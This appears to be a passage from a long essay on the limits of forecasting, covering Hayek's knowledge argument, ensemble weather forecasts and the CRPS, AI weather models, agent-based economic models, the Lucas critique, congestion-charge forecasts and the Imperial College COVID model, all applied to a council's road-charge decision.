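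Hands also reports the main objection, from Alkistis Elliott-Graves's work on invasive species. Conservationists need to know whether a particular plant will take over a particular lake. A framework that covers every possible cause of invasion can explain invasions in general without helping them predict what will happen in that lake. She found such a framework uninformative and expected its predictions to be ambiguous or misleading. Hands thinks that whether predicting a pattern is good enough depends on the purpose, and he accepts that it is not good enough for hers.

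A council choosing between road charges and a tram line is closer to the conservationist than to the theorist. Both plans should reduce car traffic, so a prediction that traffic will fall can't help the council choose. It needs to know how much traffic would fall under each plan, and a pure pattern prediction doesn't include that.

The objection is weaker when plans differ in kind. Suppose the planner offers two versions of the road charges, one with a sudden price rise at seven o'clock and another with a gradual rise from six. The pattern prediction about early departures implies that the first version will produce a rush just before seven, but gives no reason to expect one under the second. A council that wants to avoid such a rush can choose between them without any figures.

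Rough figures can also be enough. If a survey lets the planner estimate that the charges would cut traffic in the centre by 5 to 20% and the tram would cut it by 2 to 4%, the charges are better on that criterion. If the tram's range were 3 to 12%, the two ranges would overlap and the council would need better data. Hayek's essays don't settle how far a planner can narrow such ranges in practice, which has to be judged from the record of forecasting models.

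### AI and central planning

Hayek's argument about prediction grew out of a dispute over whether a government could centrally plan an economy. In 1935 he argued, among other things, that planners would have to solve hundreds of thousands of equations, which was far beyond anyone's ability at the time. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *The Computer and the Market* (1967) that a computer could now do it in less than a second. By the time of his Nobel lecture, Hayek was willing to assume that the calculation was easy, and his objection was about the facts it requires.

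Hayek had described those facts in 1945 as "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", in a passage quoted in *Knowledge's Limits and a Nobel Economist's Humility*. Each person knows things about their own work and surroundings that nobody else knows, and can use that knowledge only if they make the decision themselves or take an active part in it. Market prices let people respond to facts that others know without anyone having to collect them all.

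Lange's reply was about calculation, so it didn't address this argument. AI may weaken the argument more, because AI systems can collect and interpret information as well as calculate. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), argue that AI can make local know-how possible to record and pass on, and can process far more of it than people could. Both changes weaken the case for leaving decisions to people on the spot.

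The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a position closer to Hayek's in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023). He accepts that algorithms often predict better than people when there are many similar past cases, as in decisions about bail or about which patients to test for a heart attack. But he argues that they struggle when the outcome depends on how people influence each other, on mood and timing, on preferences that people hide, or on sudden shocks. He compares these limits to those Hayek saw in central planners. He leaves open how much these limits will shrink with more data.

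The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because "local knowledge" covers different things. Fiori distinguishes *dispersed* knowledge, facts scattered among many people, from *inarticulate* knowledge, habits and skills that people use but can't put into words. Much dispersed knowledge now leaves a record. A planner could use phone and ticket machine data to learn where a city's residents were at eight this morning, which no economist could have done in 1945. Inarticulate knowledge is harder to collect, though an AI system that watched enough skilled people at work might infer some of it.

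Economists in Hayek's tradition add that some of the facts a planner needs don't exist yet. A night-shift cleaner may not know what she would do if her bus were too full to board. She and the planner will find out when it happens, after she has talked to her manager and neighbours. Records of her past journeys can support a guess, but they come from a city without road charges. The planner could learn more by introducing the charges in one district for a few months, which would also give the council evidence besides the planner's forecast.

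## Ensemble forecasts in weather and climate science

Hayek left open how narrow a forecaster can make the range around a pattern prediction. Weather forecasters have worked on that problem for decades, and unlike forecasters in most fields, they soon learn how wrong they were. For the month ahead, they publish probabilities rather than day-by-day descriptions, and they keep records of how well those probabilities matched the weather.

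### How fast errors grow

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted to look again at part of a simulated weather run. He typed in starting values from a printout that showed three decimal places, although the computer stored six, so 0.506127 became 0.506. Rounding was the only change. The new run followed the old one at first, then drifted away, and after about two simulated months the two had nothing in common.

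This growth of small errors is called chaos, and a faster computer doesn't prevent it. Suppose forecasters know today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees, and the error doubles every day. After seven days the error is 12.8 degrees and the forecast is useless. Halving the starting error would gain one day, and cutting it to a tenth would gain a little over three. Each extra day requires halving the starting error again, but under these assumptions there is no final limit, and with good enough instruments a forecast could run for months.

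In 1969 Lorenz argued that there is a limit to how far ahead weather can be forecast, however small the starting errors. Errors in small features, such as a single thundercloud, grow much faster than errors in large ones, such as a storm system, and then spread to them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an error takes four days to spread from features 1,000 km wide to features 2,000 km wide, two days from 500 to 1,000 km, one day from 250 to 500 km, and so on. The total time, 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … days, never reaches eight, however small the feature in which the error started. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "real" butterfly effect for this limit. In the physics-based weather model it examined, the tiniest starting differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so shrinking them further helped less and less.

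*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere. Other scientists extrapolated the limit from that result. More recent models give slightly longer limits. In one study that Vonich and Hakim cite, cutting the errors in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth of their current size would extend skillful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In other studies they cite, errors level off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

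### From one run to fifty

An *ensemble forecast* is many runs of a model from slightly different starting points, reported as a range of outcomes with probabilities. The best-known one comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, describe its physics-based model as the field's gold standard. ECMWF makes the forecast roughly like this:

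1. It estimates the current state of the atmosphere by combining observations with a short forecast from a few hours earlier. This estimate, the *analysis*, always contains errors.
2. It makes 50 altered copies of the analysis. The changes are about as large as the errors probably are, and some have shapes that mathematicians expect to grow fastest.
3. It runs the model from each copy. The program also randomly varies the formulas for processes too small for the model's grid, because those formulas are uncertain too.
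4. It counts. If 15 of the 50 runs bring more than 10 mm of rain to a town on Friday, the probability is 30%.

Each run is a complete and consistent possible future, but a list of separate probabilities leaves out which events happen together. Suppose each of two rivers floods in 10 of the 50 runs. A reader given only "20%" for each river can't tell how likely both are to flood at once, which matters if the district has only one rescue team. Someone who has the runs can count how many contain both floods.

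### Calibration and the CRPS

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. It should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain.

For quantities such as temperature, forecasters compare the spread of the runs with the size of the error. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, explain that in a well-tuned ensemble the two should match on average, and the spread should also be wider on days that turn out to be harder to forecast. To test this, they sort forecasts into groups by spread and compute the average error in each group. The spread is only a moderate guide to the error one day ahead, but six days ahead it generally indicates where and when the errors will be large.

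Calibration alone is cheap. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone. Forecasters therefore also use a score that rewards a narrow forecast when it is right, the *continuous ranked probability score*:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is what happened, X and X′ are two runs picked independently at random from the ensemble, and E is the average over all possible picks. The first term is the average size of a run's error. The second lowers the score when the runs are spread out, so a forecaster who admits uncertainty isn't fully penalized for it. A lower score is better, and the score has the same units as the forecast.

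Suppose an ensemble has two runs, one forecasting 10 mm of rain and the other 14 mm, and 12 mm falls. Each run misses by 2 mm. If two runs are picked at random and the same run can be picked twice, they differ by 0 mm half the time and by 4 mm half the time. The average difference is therefore 2 mm, and the credit is half that, 1 mm.

| Runs (mm) | Observed (mm) | Average miss | Credit for spread | CRPS |
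|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 14 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 only | 12 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 12 only | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 22 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The pair of 2 and 22 mm is centred on the right answer but scores worse than the single wrong forecast of 10 mm, so vagueness worsens the score. The score is also *proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

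### Skill at different ranges

Haiden and colleagues report how ECMWF's forecasts performed at ranges from a day to several months. Some of their results are for a single unaltered run rather than the ensemble.

| Range | Record of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts |
|---|---|
| 3 days | A single run misplaces the centre of a tropical cyclone by slightly under 150 km on average |
| 5 days | About 3% of ensemble temperature forecasts are badly wrong (a CRPS above 5 degrees), down from about 7% twenty years ago |
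| About 7 days | The ensemble's rain forecasts are still about 10% better than a forecast from past climate alone |
| 12 to 18 days | Forecasts of unusually cold winter weeks beat the assumption that the previous week's conditions will continue |
| 19 to 32 days | The same has held for the last couple of winters, when that assumption did unusually badly |
| Months | Generally high skill in the tropics, mostly low or insignificant skill in Europe |

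Forecast accuracy also varies widely between places, which averages don't show. In *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, Haiden (2026) finds that the typical error in temperature at five days is 2.7 degrees in the US Midwest and 4.7 degrees in Siberia. For extreme temperatures, Haiden finds some skill out to the fifth week, with the steepest drop around the middle of the third.

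Calibration takes continual adjustment. In November 2024 ECMWF upgraded its model in ways that widened the spread of its surface wind forecasts. The CRPS for winter winds in the northern hemisphere improved by 12% one day ahead and 6% ten days ahead, but individual runs began to produce rather extreme scenarios. The next upgrade, in 2026, reduced the spread. Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026), in *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*, report that the wind scores then got 1 to 3% worse, partly because of the reduced spread, although the average of the runs had become slightly more accurate. ECMWF could measure this trade-off only because it could compare both versions' forecasts with past winds.

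### Ensembles from AI models

A newer kind of weather model is a neural network with no equations of physics, which learns from decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from recent ones.

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, makes an ensemble with a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and refines it in stages into a plausible weather map. It produces a map 12 hours ahead, uses that map as input for the next one, and continues to day 15. Different noise leads to a different run. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023), in *GenCast*, report that it produces a 15-day run in eight minutes and beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. However, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) points out that the test compared GenCast with a later reconstruction of the weather, and ECMWF's ensemble with ECMWF's own operational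 analysis.

ECMWF put its own AI ensemble, AIFS-ENS, into operation on 1 July 2025. It has 51 members on a 31 km grid, compared with 9 km for the physics-based ensemble, according to ECMWF's announcement. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* describes how the network is trained. For each past case, the program injects random noise into the network to produce a small group of forecasts (ECMWF uses four), scores the group with a version of the CRPS, and adjusts the network. Groups whose forecasts vary too little or too much score badly, so the network learns to turn noise into a realistic range of weather.

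The ordinary CRPS understates the spread of such small groups because it compares each run with itself as well as with the others. A "fair" version leaves out each run's comparison with itself, but if three of four runs match the outcome exactly, it gives a perfect score of 0 however wrong the fourth is. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) therefore uses an "almost fair" version between the two.

ECMWF's own comparisons favour the AI ensemble. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that it typically reduces error by 5 to 15% several days ahead. The reduction for rain is about 10%, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning. Haiden found that the AI ensemble made 10 to 20% fewer large temperature errors in winter outside the tropics, and its spread matched its errors more closely. It does worse in mountainous areas and makes tropical cyclones too weak, although it places them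 better.

Kocsis and Baran found the opposite when they compared uncorrected forecasts, with the physics-based ensemble substantially better at every range they examined. The two findings may be compatible, because the AI ensemble's advantage varies with the quantity being forecast and the region, but they make it unsafe to claim that AI forecasts are better in general. The AI system has a clearer advantage in speed and energy use, since Kocsis and Baran report that it is ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

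Haiden and colleagues found that AI models' lead over the physics-based model tends to shrink unless the AI models are retrained on recent data. ECMWF released a second version of AIFS-ENS in 2026, adding newer data to the final stage of training.

Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) describe Google's latest model in *WeatherNext 3*. It produces an ensemble of 64 runs that reaches 15 days ahead, and it starts afresh every hour from new satellite images. A network forecasts the cases it trained on better than new ones, so it learns a spread that is too narrow for real use. To correct this overconfidence, the program randomly switches off parts of the network. During training, all the runs in a group share the same missing parts, so the network can't use the switching to spread its runs. In real forecasts, each run gets its own missing parts, which makes the runs disagree more. Rasp and colleagues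 claim the best results yet for this kind of forecast, based on their own tests. They also found that the model was unexpectedly bad at one of its sunlight variables, and they don't publish forecasts of it.

### The dispute over the two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim used an AI model to challenge the limit. They ran GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that makes one forecast instead of an ensemble, from a date in 2020. They compared its forecast with the weather that followed and calculated how each starting value had contributed to the error. Then they nudged the starting values to reduce the error, and repeated this many times while lengthening the forecast in steps of three days.

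Across 732 starting times, the forecast error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In a subset of 61 cases, tuning the starting conditions over 32 days produced forecasts that stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts in advance, because the method uses data on the weather it forecasts. Vonich and Hakim claim only that some starting points give accurate forecasts for four weeks. They argue that none would if small errors ruined every forecast after two weeks.

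A simple example shows why hindsight weakens this argument. Suppose a rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point. If someone tosses a coin twenty times, writes heads as 1 and tails as 0, and uses the results as the binary digits of the starting number, the rule reproduces all twenty tosses in order. It can do this because the starting number already contains the results, although nobody could have predicted any of them before the tosses.

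The weather forecasts had less room for overfitting. In the 32-day cases, Vonich and Hakim could adjust only about 1.6% as many numbers as the forecast had to match, though neighbouring places and hours have similar weather, so the forecast had fewer independent numbers to match than this ratio implies. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in an analysis. On average, they strengthened the circulation of air between the equator and the subtropics, which other evidence suggests the analyses make too weak.

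The tuned starting points helped less when Vonich and Hakim gave them to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei. Its four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. A large part of GraphCast's improvement therefore probably came from cancelling that model's errors, as Vonich and Hakim partly accept.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that AI models learn a smoother atmosphere, in which errors grow slowly, because their training data leave out the small, fast parts. They tested this on a toy system with 8 large, slow variables and 256 small, fast ones. Networks trained on only the large variables, at long time steps, showed no butterfly effect. When the same kind of network was trained on all the variables, its errors grew explosively, and its forecasts of the large variables were about seven times worse.

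Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions for different time steps, shows a similar pattern. The version that moves a day at a time made forecasts that stayed useful for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the version that moves an hour at a time. Some of that gap may come from applying an imperfect network 24 times as often.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to run the weather backwards, and these had skill for 6.5 days into the past, although solutions to the equations of physics diverge almost at once when run in reverse. Long forecasts from such networks may therefore reflect the smoothed atmosphere more than the real one. Vonich and Hakim instead interpret the missing butterfly effect as a sign that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly. A better forecast issued in advance would do much to settle this disagreement, but they describe finding the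 right starting points in real time as an open question.

In the toy system, the model with less detail gave the better forecast of the large-scale outcome. This weakens one assumption behind the road-charge argument, whoever is right about the limit. A planner that simulated every driver might forecast the average journey time less accurately than one that did not.

### Forecasting the climate without the weather

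Forecasters can predict that next July will be warmer in Reading than next January, even though they cannot predict the temperature there on a particular July day, because the seasonal difference depends on the angle of the sun instead of on today's weather. Lorenz distinguished between predictions that start from the present state and those that follow from outside conditions.

The chaotic rule that turns x into 4x(1−x) has predictable long-run statistics, even though its individual values soon become unpredictable. After fifty steps, a starting value known to 15 decimal places is useless for predicting x. Yet from almost any start, x is below one quarter on a third of its steps. Someone can therefore forecast with great confidence that x will be below one quarter on about a third of the next million steps, but the best available forecast for step 1,000 alone is a one-in-three chance that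 x will be below one quarter.

Climate scientists forecast the statistics of weather. Greenhouse gases change the balance between the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it sends back to space, which shifts the odds of hot and cold days even though their order remains unpredictable. Seasonal forecasts fall between weather and climate forecasts, and they rely on the oceans changing slowly enough that their present state helps predict conditions months ahead. Haiden and colleagues report that ECMWF's seasonal model predicted the tropical Pacific's 2024 shift from warm El Niño conditions to cool La Niña ones, though its early forecasts showed the change happening faster than it did.

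A *large climate ensemble* is a set of dozens of runs of one climate model with identical greenhouse gases and almost identical starting points. In some ensembles, the starting air temperatures differ only by an amount similar to the computer's rounding error. The whole planet warms by nearly the same amount in every run, but regional warming varies. Over several decades, one run may show strong winter warming in a place where another shows very little. Since the model and the gases are the same, these differences come entirely from chance variation.

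Suppose winters in a city warm by 1.5 degrees over fifty years on average in such an ensemble, and individual runs typically differ from this by 0.7 degrees. (The figures are invented.) With 100 runs, scientists know the model's average to within about 0.07 degrees. But only one future will happen, so the uncertainty about the city's actual warming stays at 0.7 degrees however many runs they add. About one run in sixty would show the city's winters getting colder. A better model could correct the average, but it couldn't remove the chance variation.

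### What carries over to a plan

In its two pages, the council promised that car journeys into the centre would become six minutes shorter. An ensemble version might read: "In 80 of 100 simulations, journeys become 3 to 8 minutes shorter. In 6, they become longer." This is one line longer and more honest. A short summary can therefore be faithful even when nobody can predict the system in detail, provided that the probabilities are right.

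Weather forecasters have good evidence that their probabilities are nearly right, because they can check them against many outcomes. ECMWF issues its full global forecast twice a day, or 730 times a year, and it compared the old and new versions on more than 400 ensemble forecasts before introducing its 2024 upgrade. The council will introduce road charges only once. If the planner gives longer journeys a 6% chance and journeys do become longer, that one outcome is too little evidence to tell whether the 6% was right.

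A record across many plans would help, but it would be slow to build. Suppose a planner gives its main claim a 90% chance in each of 20 plans, and only 15 of the claims come true. A well-calibrated planner would do that badly about 4% of the time, so the council would have reason to be suspicious. But at two large plans a year, collecting that record would take ten years. The planner could make hundreds of smaller forecasts within one plan, such as the traffic on each street, but one wrong assumption about drivers could make them all inaccurate.

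The planner could also "forecast" the effects of road charges that other cities introduced years ago, much as weather centres rerun current models on past dates. But an AI system may have read how those charges turned out, so its forecasts could benefit from hindsight. Vonich and Hakim's results show how impressive a forecast can look when its maker used the outcome to produce it.

A new plan may also be unlike anything the planner learned from. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention research in which AI weather models failed to forecast extremes stronger than any in their training data. They also mention work in which simplified models that lacked some variables could not reproduce the response to a change imposed from outside, as road charges would be.

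A narrow range can also be wrong, because an ensemble shows only the uncertainty that its makers chose to vary. If all 100 traffic simulations assume that nobody changes jobs because of the charges, their agreement is no evidence that nobody will. ECMWF's seasonal model, which is far better tested than any city model, predicted 8 tropical storms, give or take 2, in the South Indian Ocean in 2024–25, and there were 13. Under the CRPS, where lower is better, two runs of 7 and 9 storms would score 4.5 against that outcome, and two runs of 4 and 12, with the same average, would score 3.

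Using several models can widen a range that is too narrow. Haiden and colleagues found that a group of models from different centres estimated the 2024 Pacific cooling somewhat better than ECMWF's model alone, because some tended to be too cold, which offset its tendency to be too warm. This works only if the models make different mistakes. That year ECMWF's model predicted 23 Atlantic storms, give or take 4, and a season about twice as intense as average. There were 18 storms, the intensity was about 20% above average, and forecasts from other centres had also been too high.

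## Agent-based simulations and their record in predicting policy

Policy forecasters can check their predictions far less often than weather forecasters can. But they have built simulations of millions of individual people, and later events can test some of the predictions. If full simulation is the only way to learn what some plans do, it matters how accurate simulations of whole societies have been.

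### How an agent-based model works

An *agent-based model* simulates many agents, such as people, firms or public offices, that follow rules and affect one another. The program works out what each agent does, and the modeller adds up the results, since the program has no formula for the national total or the city average. Large-scale patterns in such a model are weakly emergent, because people find them by running it.

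*Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), a review, calls a model of Austria the most influential agent-based model of a whole economy. Poledna, Miess and colleagues built it at a one-to-one scale in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023). The version for the end of 2010 has 4,729,215 economically active people and 4,130,385 inactive ones, plus firms in 62 industries, a banking sector, a central bank and a government.

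The agents follow rules of thumb. A firm guesses how much it will sell, sets a price, and buys labour and materials in fixed proportions. A customer picks a seller at random, with cheaper and larger firms more likely to come up. To guess the future, every agent uses the same formula:

next quarter's value = α × this quarter's value + β

Economists call this an AR(1) rule. The agents re-estimate α and β every quarter from the data so far.

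The modellers then choose the numbers in the rules, a step they call calibration, though weather forecasters use the word differently. Poledna and colleagues took most of the numbers from official statistics. They took head counts from censuses and the proportions of materials from input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Tax rates and the share of income that households spend on consumption, about 94%, came from national accounts.

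The program then runs one quarter at a time:

1. Every agent updates its guesses about growth and inflation.
2. The program draws random shocks to exports, imports, government spending and the agents' guesses.
3. Firms look for loans and workers, in random order.
4. Firms produce, and customers search for sellers.
5. The program updates every agent's accounts.

In the model, a firm goes bankrupt when its debts exceed its assets. Its suppliers lose a customer, and its workers lose their wages and spend less, so other firms may fail too. This chain of failures results from the program's rules, though none of them describes it. Poledna and colleagues ran the model for up to twelve quarters, 500 times from each starting point, and used the average as the forecast.

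### Many settings fit the same past

A model with many adjustable numbers can reproduce the same history in many ways. Suppose roadworks once made 6% of a city's drivers change the hours they drive. One modeller could assume that 60% of drivers have flexible hours and that one in ten of them changed. Another could assume that 10% have flexible hours and that six in ten of them changed. Both models reproduce the 6% exactly. Now the council proposes a charge so high that every driver who can change hours will do so. The first model forecasts that 60% of drivers will change, and the second forecasts 10%.

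Poledna and colleagues acknowledge that economists have long criticized agent-based models because a modeller with enough adjustable settings can generate almost any output. Reproducing familiar patterns such as booms and slumps is therefore a weak test. Taking the settings from statistics leaves less room for adjustment. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024), which extends the approach to 38 countries, instead estimates how probable each combination of settings is, given past data, and draws 1,000 runs from the whole range. In the roadworks example, this would give the council a wide range of forecasts instead of one arbitrary figure.

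In a *fit*, modellers compare a model with data they could use when choosing its parameters. The first data-driven model of a whole economy, which Barbara Bergmann published in 1974, passed such a test by matching American statistics from 1967 to 1970. In a *forecast*, modellers set the parameters before seeing the data used to test the model. If two settings fit equally well, only a forecast can show that a modeller picked the wrong one.

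Forecasts can also be unconditional or conditional. "Traffic will fall by 10% next year" is unconditional. "Traffic will fall by 10% next year if petrol prices stay the same" is conditional, and if petrol prices double, nobody learns whether it was right. Every forecast of a plan's effects is conditional on the plan, and usually on many other conditions.

### The Austrian economy

Poledna and colleagues started their model from each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019 and compared its forecasts with the actual figures. They ran the same test on three kinds of standard model. The simplest was the AR(1) formula by itself, with no agents. The second, a vector autoregression (VAR), is a larger formula that predicts each of eight quantities from the latest values of all eight. The third, a DSGE model, is a type that central banks commonly use. It assumes that households and firms plan optimally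 and understand how the economy works.

The table gives the typical error in forecasts of Austria's total output, in per cent. The last two rows show conditional forecasts, for which the models received the actual later values of exports, imports and government spending.

| Model | One quarter ahead | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) formula | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 |
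| DSGE model | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| VAR | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |
| AR(1) formula, given trade and government spending | 0.44 | 0.82 | 1.44 |
| Agent-based model, given trade and government spending | 0.44 | 0.76 | 1.26 |

A simulation of nearly nine million people was about as accurate as a formula with two coefficients. Its lead over the VAR at three years looks large, but it was not statistically significant, and Poledna and colleagues note that formulas like that VAR usually forecast poorly. They present the result as a success, and for agent-based modelling it was one, since earlier models of this kind could not compete with standard forecasts. But the result counts against the road-charge argument, because forecasting Austria's total output did not require simulating each person.

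In the conditional rows, where the agent-based model had the true figures for trade and government spending, its error at three years fell by more than half. This suggests that much of the error came from those inputs. The model takes them from outside, so a better simulation of Austrian households would not have supplied the true figures.

The test was also easier than real forecasting because Poledna and colleagues used final, revised statistics. Austria's input–output tables appear four to five years late, and the model for early 2010 used the number of inactive people from the 2011 census. The researchers left testing the model on the data available at the time to later research.

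The forecasts by industry were much less reliable than the forecast of the total. The agent-based model's error for real estate three years ahead was 3.7 times that of a VAR. Poledna and colleagues attribute this partly to the way statisticians estimate rents. The agent-based model did somewhat better than the VAR in construction and worse in information and communication. In the 38-country study, none of the models predicted Austrian investment well between 2015 and 2018.

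The preprint *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) describes a far smaller model of Austria whose agents don't forecast anything. It needs about 183,000 times fewer agent-steps, and the preprint reports that the extra behavioural detail in the larger model doesn't seem to improve forecasts of output. It attributes the accuracy of such forecasts to the input–output table. But the AR(1) formula forecast output just as well without one. A simpler explanation is that extrapolation predicts total output well in an ordinary decade and is hard to improve on.

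The case for simulating individuals is strongest for crises. Hommes and Poledna argue in *Forecasting economic crises* that economists usually solve DSGE models by assuming that the economy stays close to a steady path, which removes the feedback loops that turn a shock into a crisis. An agent-based model keeps those loops, but forecasts for Austria from 2010 to 2019 provide little evidence of whether it gets them right.

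### The Lucas critique

They also provide little evidence about deliberate changes of policy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why the effects of such changes are especially hard to predict. A statistical relationship measured under one policy depends on how people behaved while they expected that policy to continue. If the government changes the policy, people may change their behaviour, and the relationship may no longer hold.

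Suppose unemployment, in per cent, follows this rule:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − the inflation people expected)

All the records come from years when people expected 2% inflation. In the years when inflation reached 4%, unemployment was 4%. A government that looked only at the records would think that two extra points of inflation lower unemployment by one point. If it then raises inflation to 4% for good, people come to expect 4%, the gap between actual and expected inflation falls to zero, and unemployment goes back to 5% while inflation stays at 4%.

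Road charges raise the same problem. A council may have good data on how drivers responded when a bridge closed for a week. Most of them probably put up with the detour. A permanent charge gives drivers a reason to change jobs, move house or sell the car, and the data from that week would not show how many would do so.

Lucas wanted economists to model what people want and what limits them, assuming these stay the same when policy changes. DSGE models follow that approach. His critique also applies to the rules of behaviour in agent-based models. The simulated Austrians adjust their guesses about growth and inflation every quarter, but throughout a forecast they keep spending the same share of their income, which the modellers took from past accounts. If a new tax made people more cautious, the forecast would not reflect that.

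How much damage the critique does in practice is an empirical question, and cities that have introduced road charges provide some evidence.

### Stockholm and Gothenburg

Stockholm tried out a congestion charge in 2006 and made it permanent in 2007. According to *The Stockholm congestion charges*, drivers paid 2 euros to cross a ring around the inner city at peak times, 1.50 euros just before and after the peaks, and 1 euro during the rest of the day, with a maximum of 6 euros a day. Planners had forecast the effects with a transport model that had no individual agents.

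Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts*, compared those forecasts with the outcome. The planners had cared most about traffic at the bottlenecks, the number of public transport passengers, the distance driven in the centre, and traffic on the roads around the city. The model predicted all four well enough for planners to draw the right conclusions about the scheme's design. Its one major shortcoming was that the part that assigns traffic to roads was static. It calculated one steady flow for a whole period, so it could not represent a queue building up and clearing.

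The trial's best-known figure is the fall in traffic across the ring. According to a summary of *The Stockholm Congestion-Charging Trial 2006*, traffic during charging hours settled at about 22% below the previous year's level, against a target of 10 to 15%. That range was the city's goal, not the model's prediction, so the gap doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

Gothenburg introduced congestion charges in 2013. West, Börjesson and Engelson found that the forecast was close to the outcome at peak times, for both traffic across the charging boundary and the time drivers saved. Outside the peak, traffic fell by more than the model predicted.

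So these forecasts held up despite the Lucas critique. Drivers already weighed time against money every day, through petrol, parking and bus fares, so the older data may have held up because it contained evidence of how they would respond to a toll. The plans were also simple. Stockholm had one ring and three price levels, whereas the planner in the road-charge example proposes 384,000 prices. Drivers can respond to three prices by habit, but nobody has records of how a million people behave when the price of every stretch of road changes four times an hour.

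*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (2014) reports that about two-thirds of the public opposed Stockholm's congestion charges at first, and that more than two-thirds supported them after several years. Drivers also considerably understated how much their behaviour had changed. A council that surveyed its residents before the vote could therefore be wrong about both the traffic and the residents' eventual opinion.

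### The Imperial College epidemic model

In March 2020, a model with tens of millions of simulated people influenced a major British policy decision. The Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team's *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Report 9) used the model to compare ways of slowing the epidemic. The simulated people live in households, go to school or work, and infect each other with probabilities that depend on how close they are and for how long.

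The report predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything, in a passage quoted by Links Medicus (2020), a digest of medical publications. People stayed at home and the government ordered a lockdown, so nobody could check the prediction.

The figure's rough size did not depend on simulating individuals. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) point out in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* that the disease killed about 1% of those infected, so an epidemic among 70 million susceptible people would cause many hundreds of thousands of deaths. At that rate, about 470,000 would die if two-thirds of them caught it.

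Rice and colleagues reran the model with the data available in March. The total number of deaths varied by only about 5% between runs with different random numbers, and the date of the peak by about five days. The timing of an outbreak in a particular town varied by months, and different towns had outbreaks in different runs. The model could reliably predict that outbreaks would happen somewhere, but not where or when. Rice and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data about real people, the kind of limit Hayek described.

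The model would have tracked actual deaths well with a reproduction number of about 3.5, but Report 9 mostly used 2.2 and 2.4. The reproduction number is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Ignoring immunity, one case leads to about 80 new cases in the fifth round of infection at 2.4 and about 525 at 3.5. A modest error in one input therefore makes the forecast several times too low, even when the calculation is only repeated multiplication.

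Rice and colleagues found the value of 3.5 by comparing runs with the deaths, so the match is a fit. They also started each run so that it produced about 15,600 deaths by 9 April, and they acknowledge that changing other settings could have matched the data as well. They argue that the missing number was not a failure of the model, since nobody knew it in early March. That is fair to the modellers, but a minister deciding in March needed an accurate forecast, whatever the source of the error.

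Their study also found that closing schools, on top of isolating the sick and their households and shielding people over 70, increased total deaths in the model. The closures held back the first wave, leaving more people who could still catch the disease. When the measures ended, the infection spread among the young and then reached older people, whose protection had also ended. Finding this surprising effect would take a simulation or a clever epidemiologist, but a minister can follow it in three sentences. It also depends on two assumptions, that most measures end after three months and that no vaccine arrives. Britain began vaccinating that December. A summary that said only "closing schools increases deaths" would have matched the model's output but been badly misleading about the real decision.

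### What changing the inputs did

In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) measured how strongly the Imperial model's results depend on its inputs. With help from the Imperial team, they chose 60 of the code's 940 inputs to study, found the 19 that affected the results most, and gave each a plausible range. They then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios on a supercomputer.

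In the first scenario, with a reproduction number of 2.4 and strict measures, Report 9 predicted 8,700 deaths and the newer version of the code 9,500. The average over the runs with varied inputs was nearly double that, and a few unlikely runs gave five or six times as many deaths as Report 9. In the second scenario, a single run with the standard inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but runs with other plausible inputs reached that number in under 200. The relative spread of the results was about three times that of the inputs in the first scenario and twice in the second.

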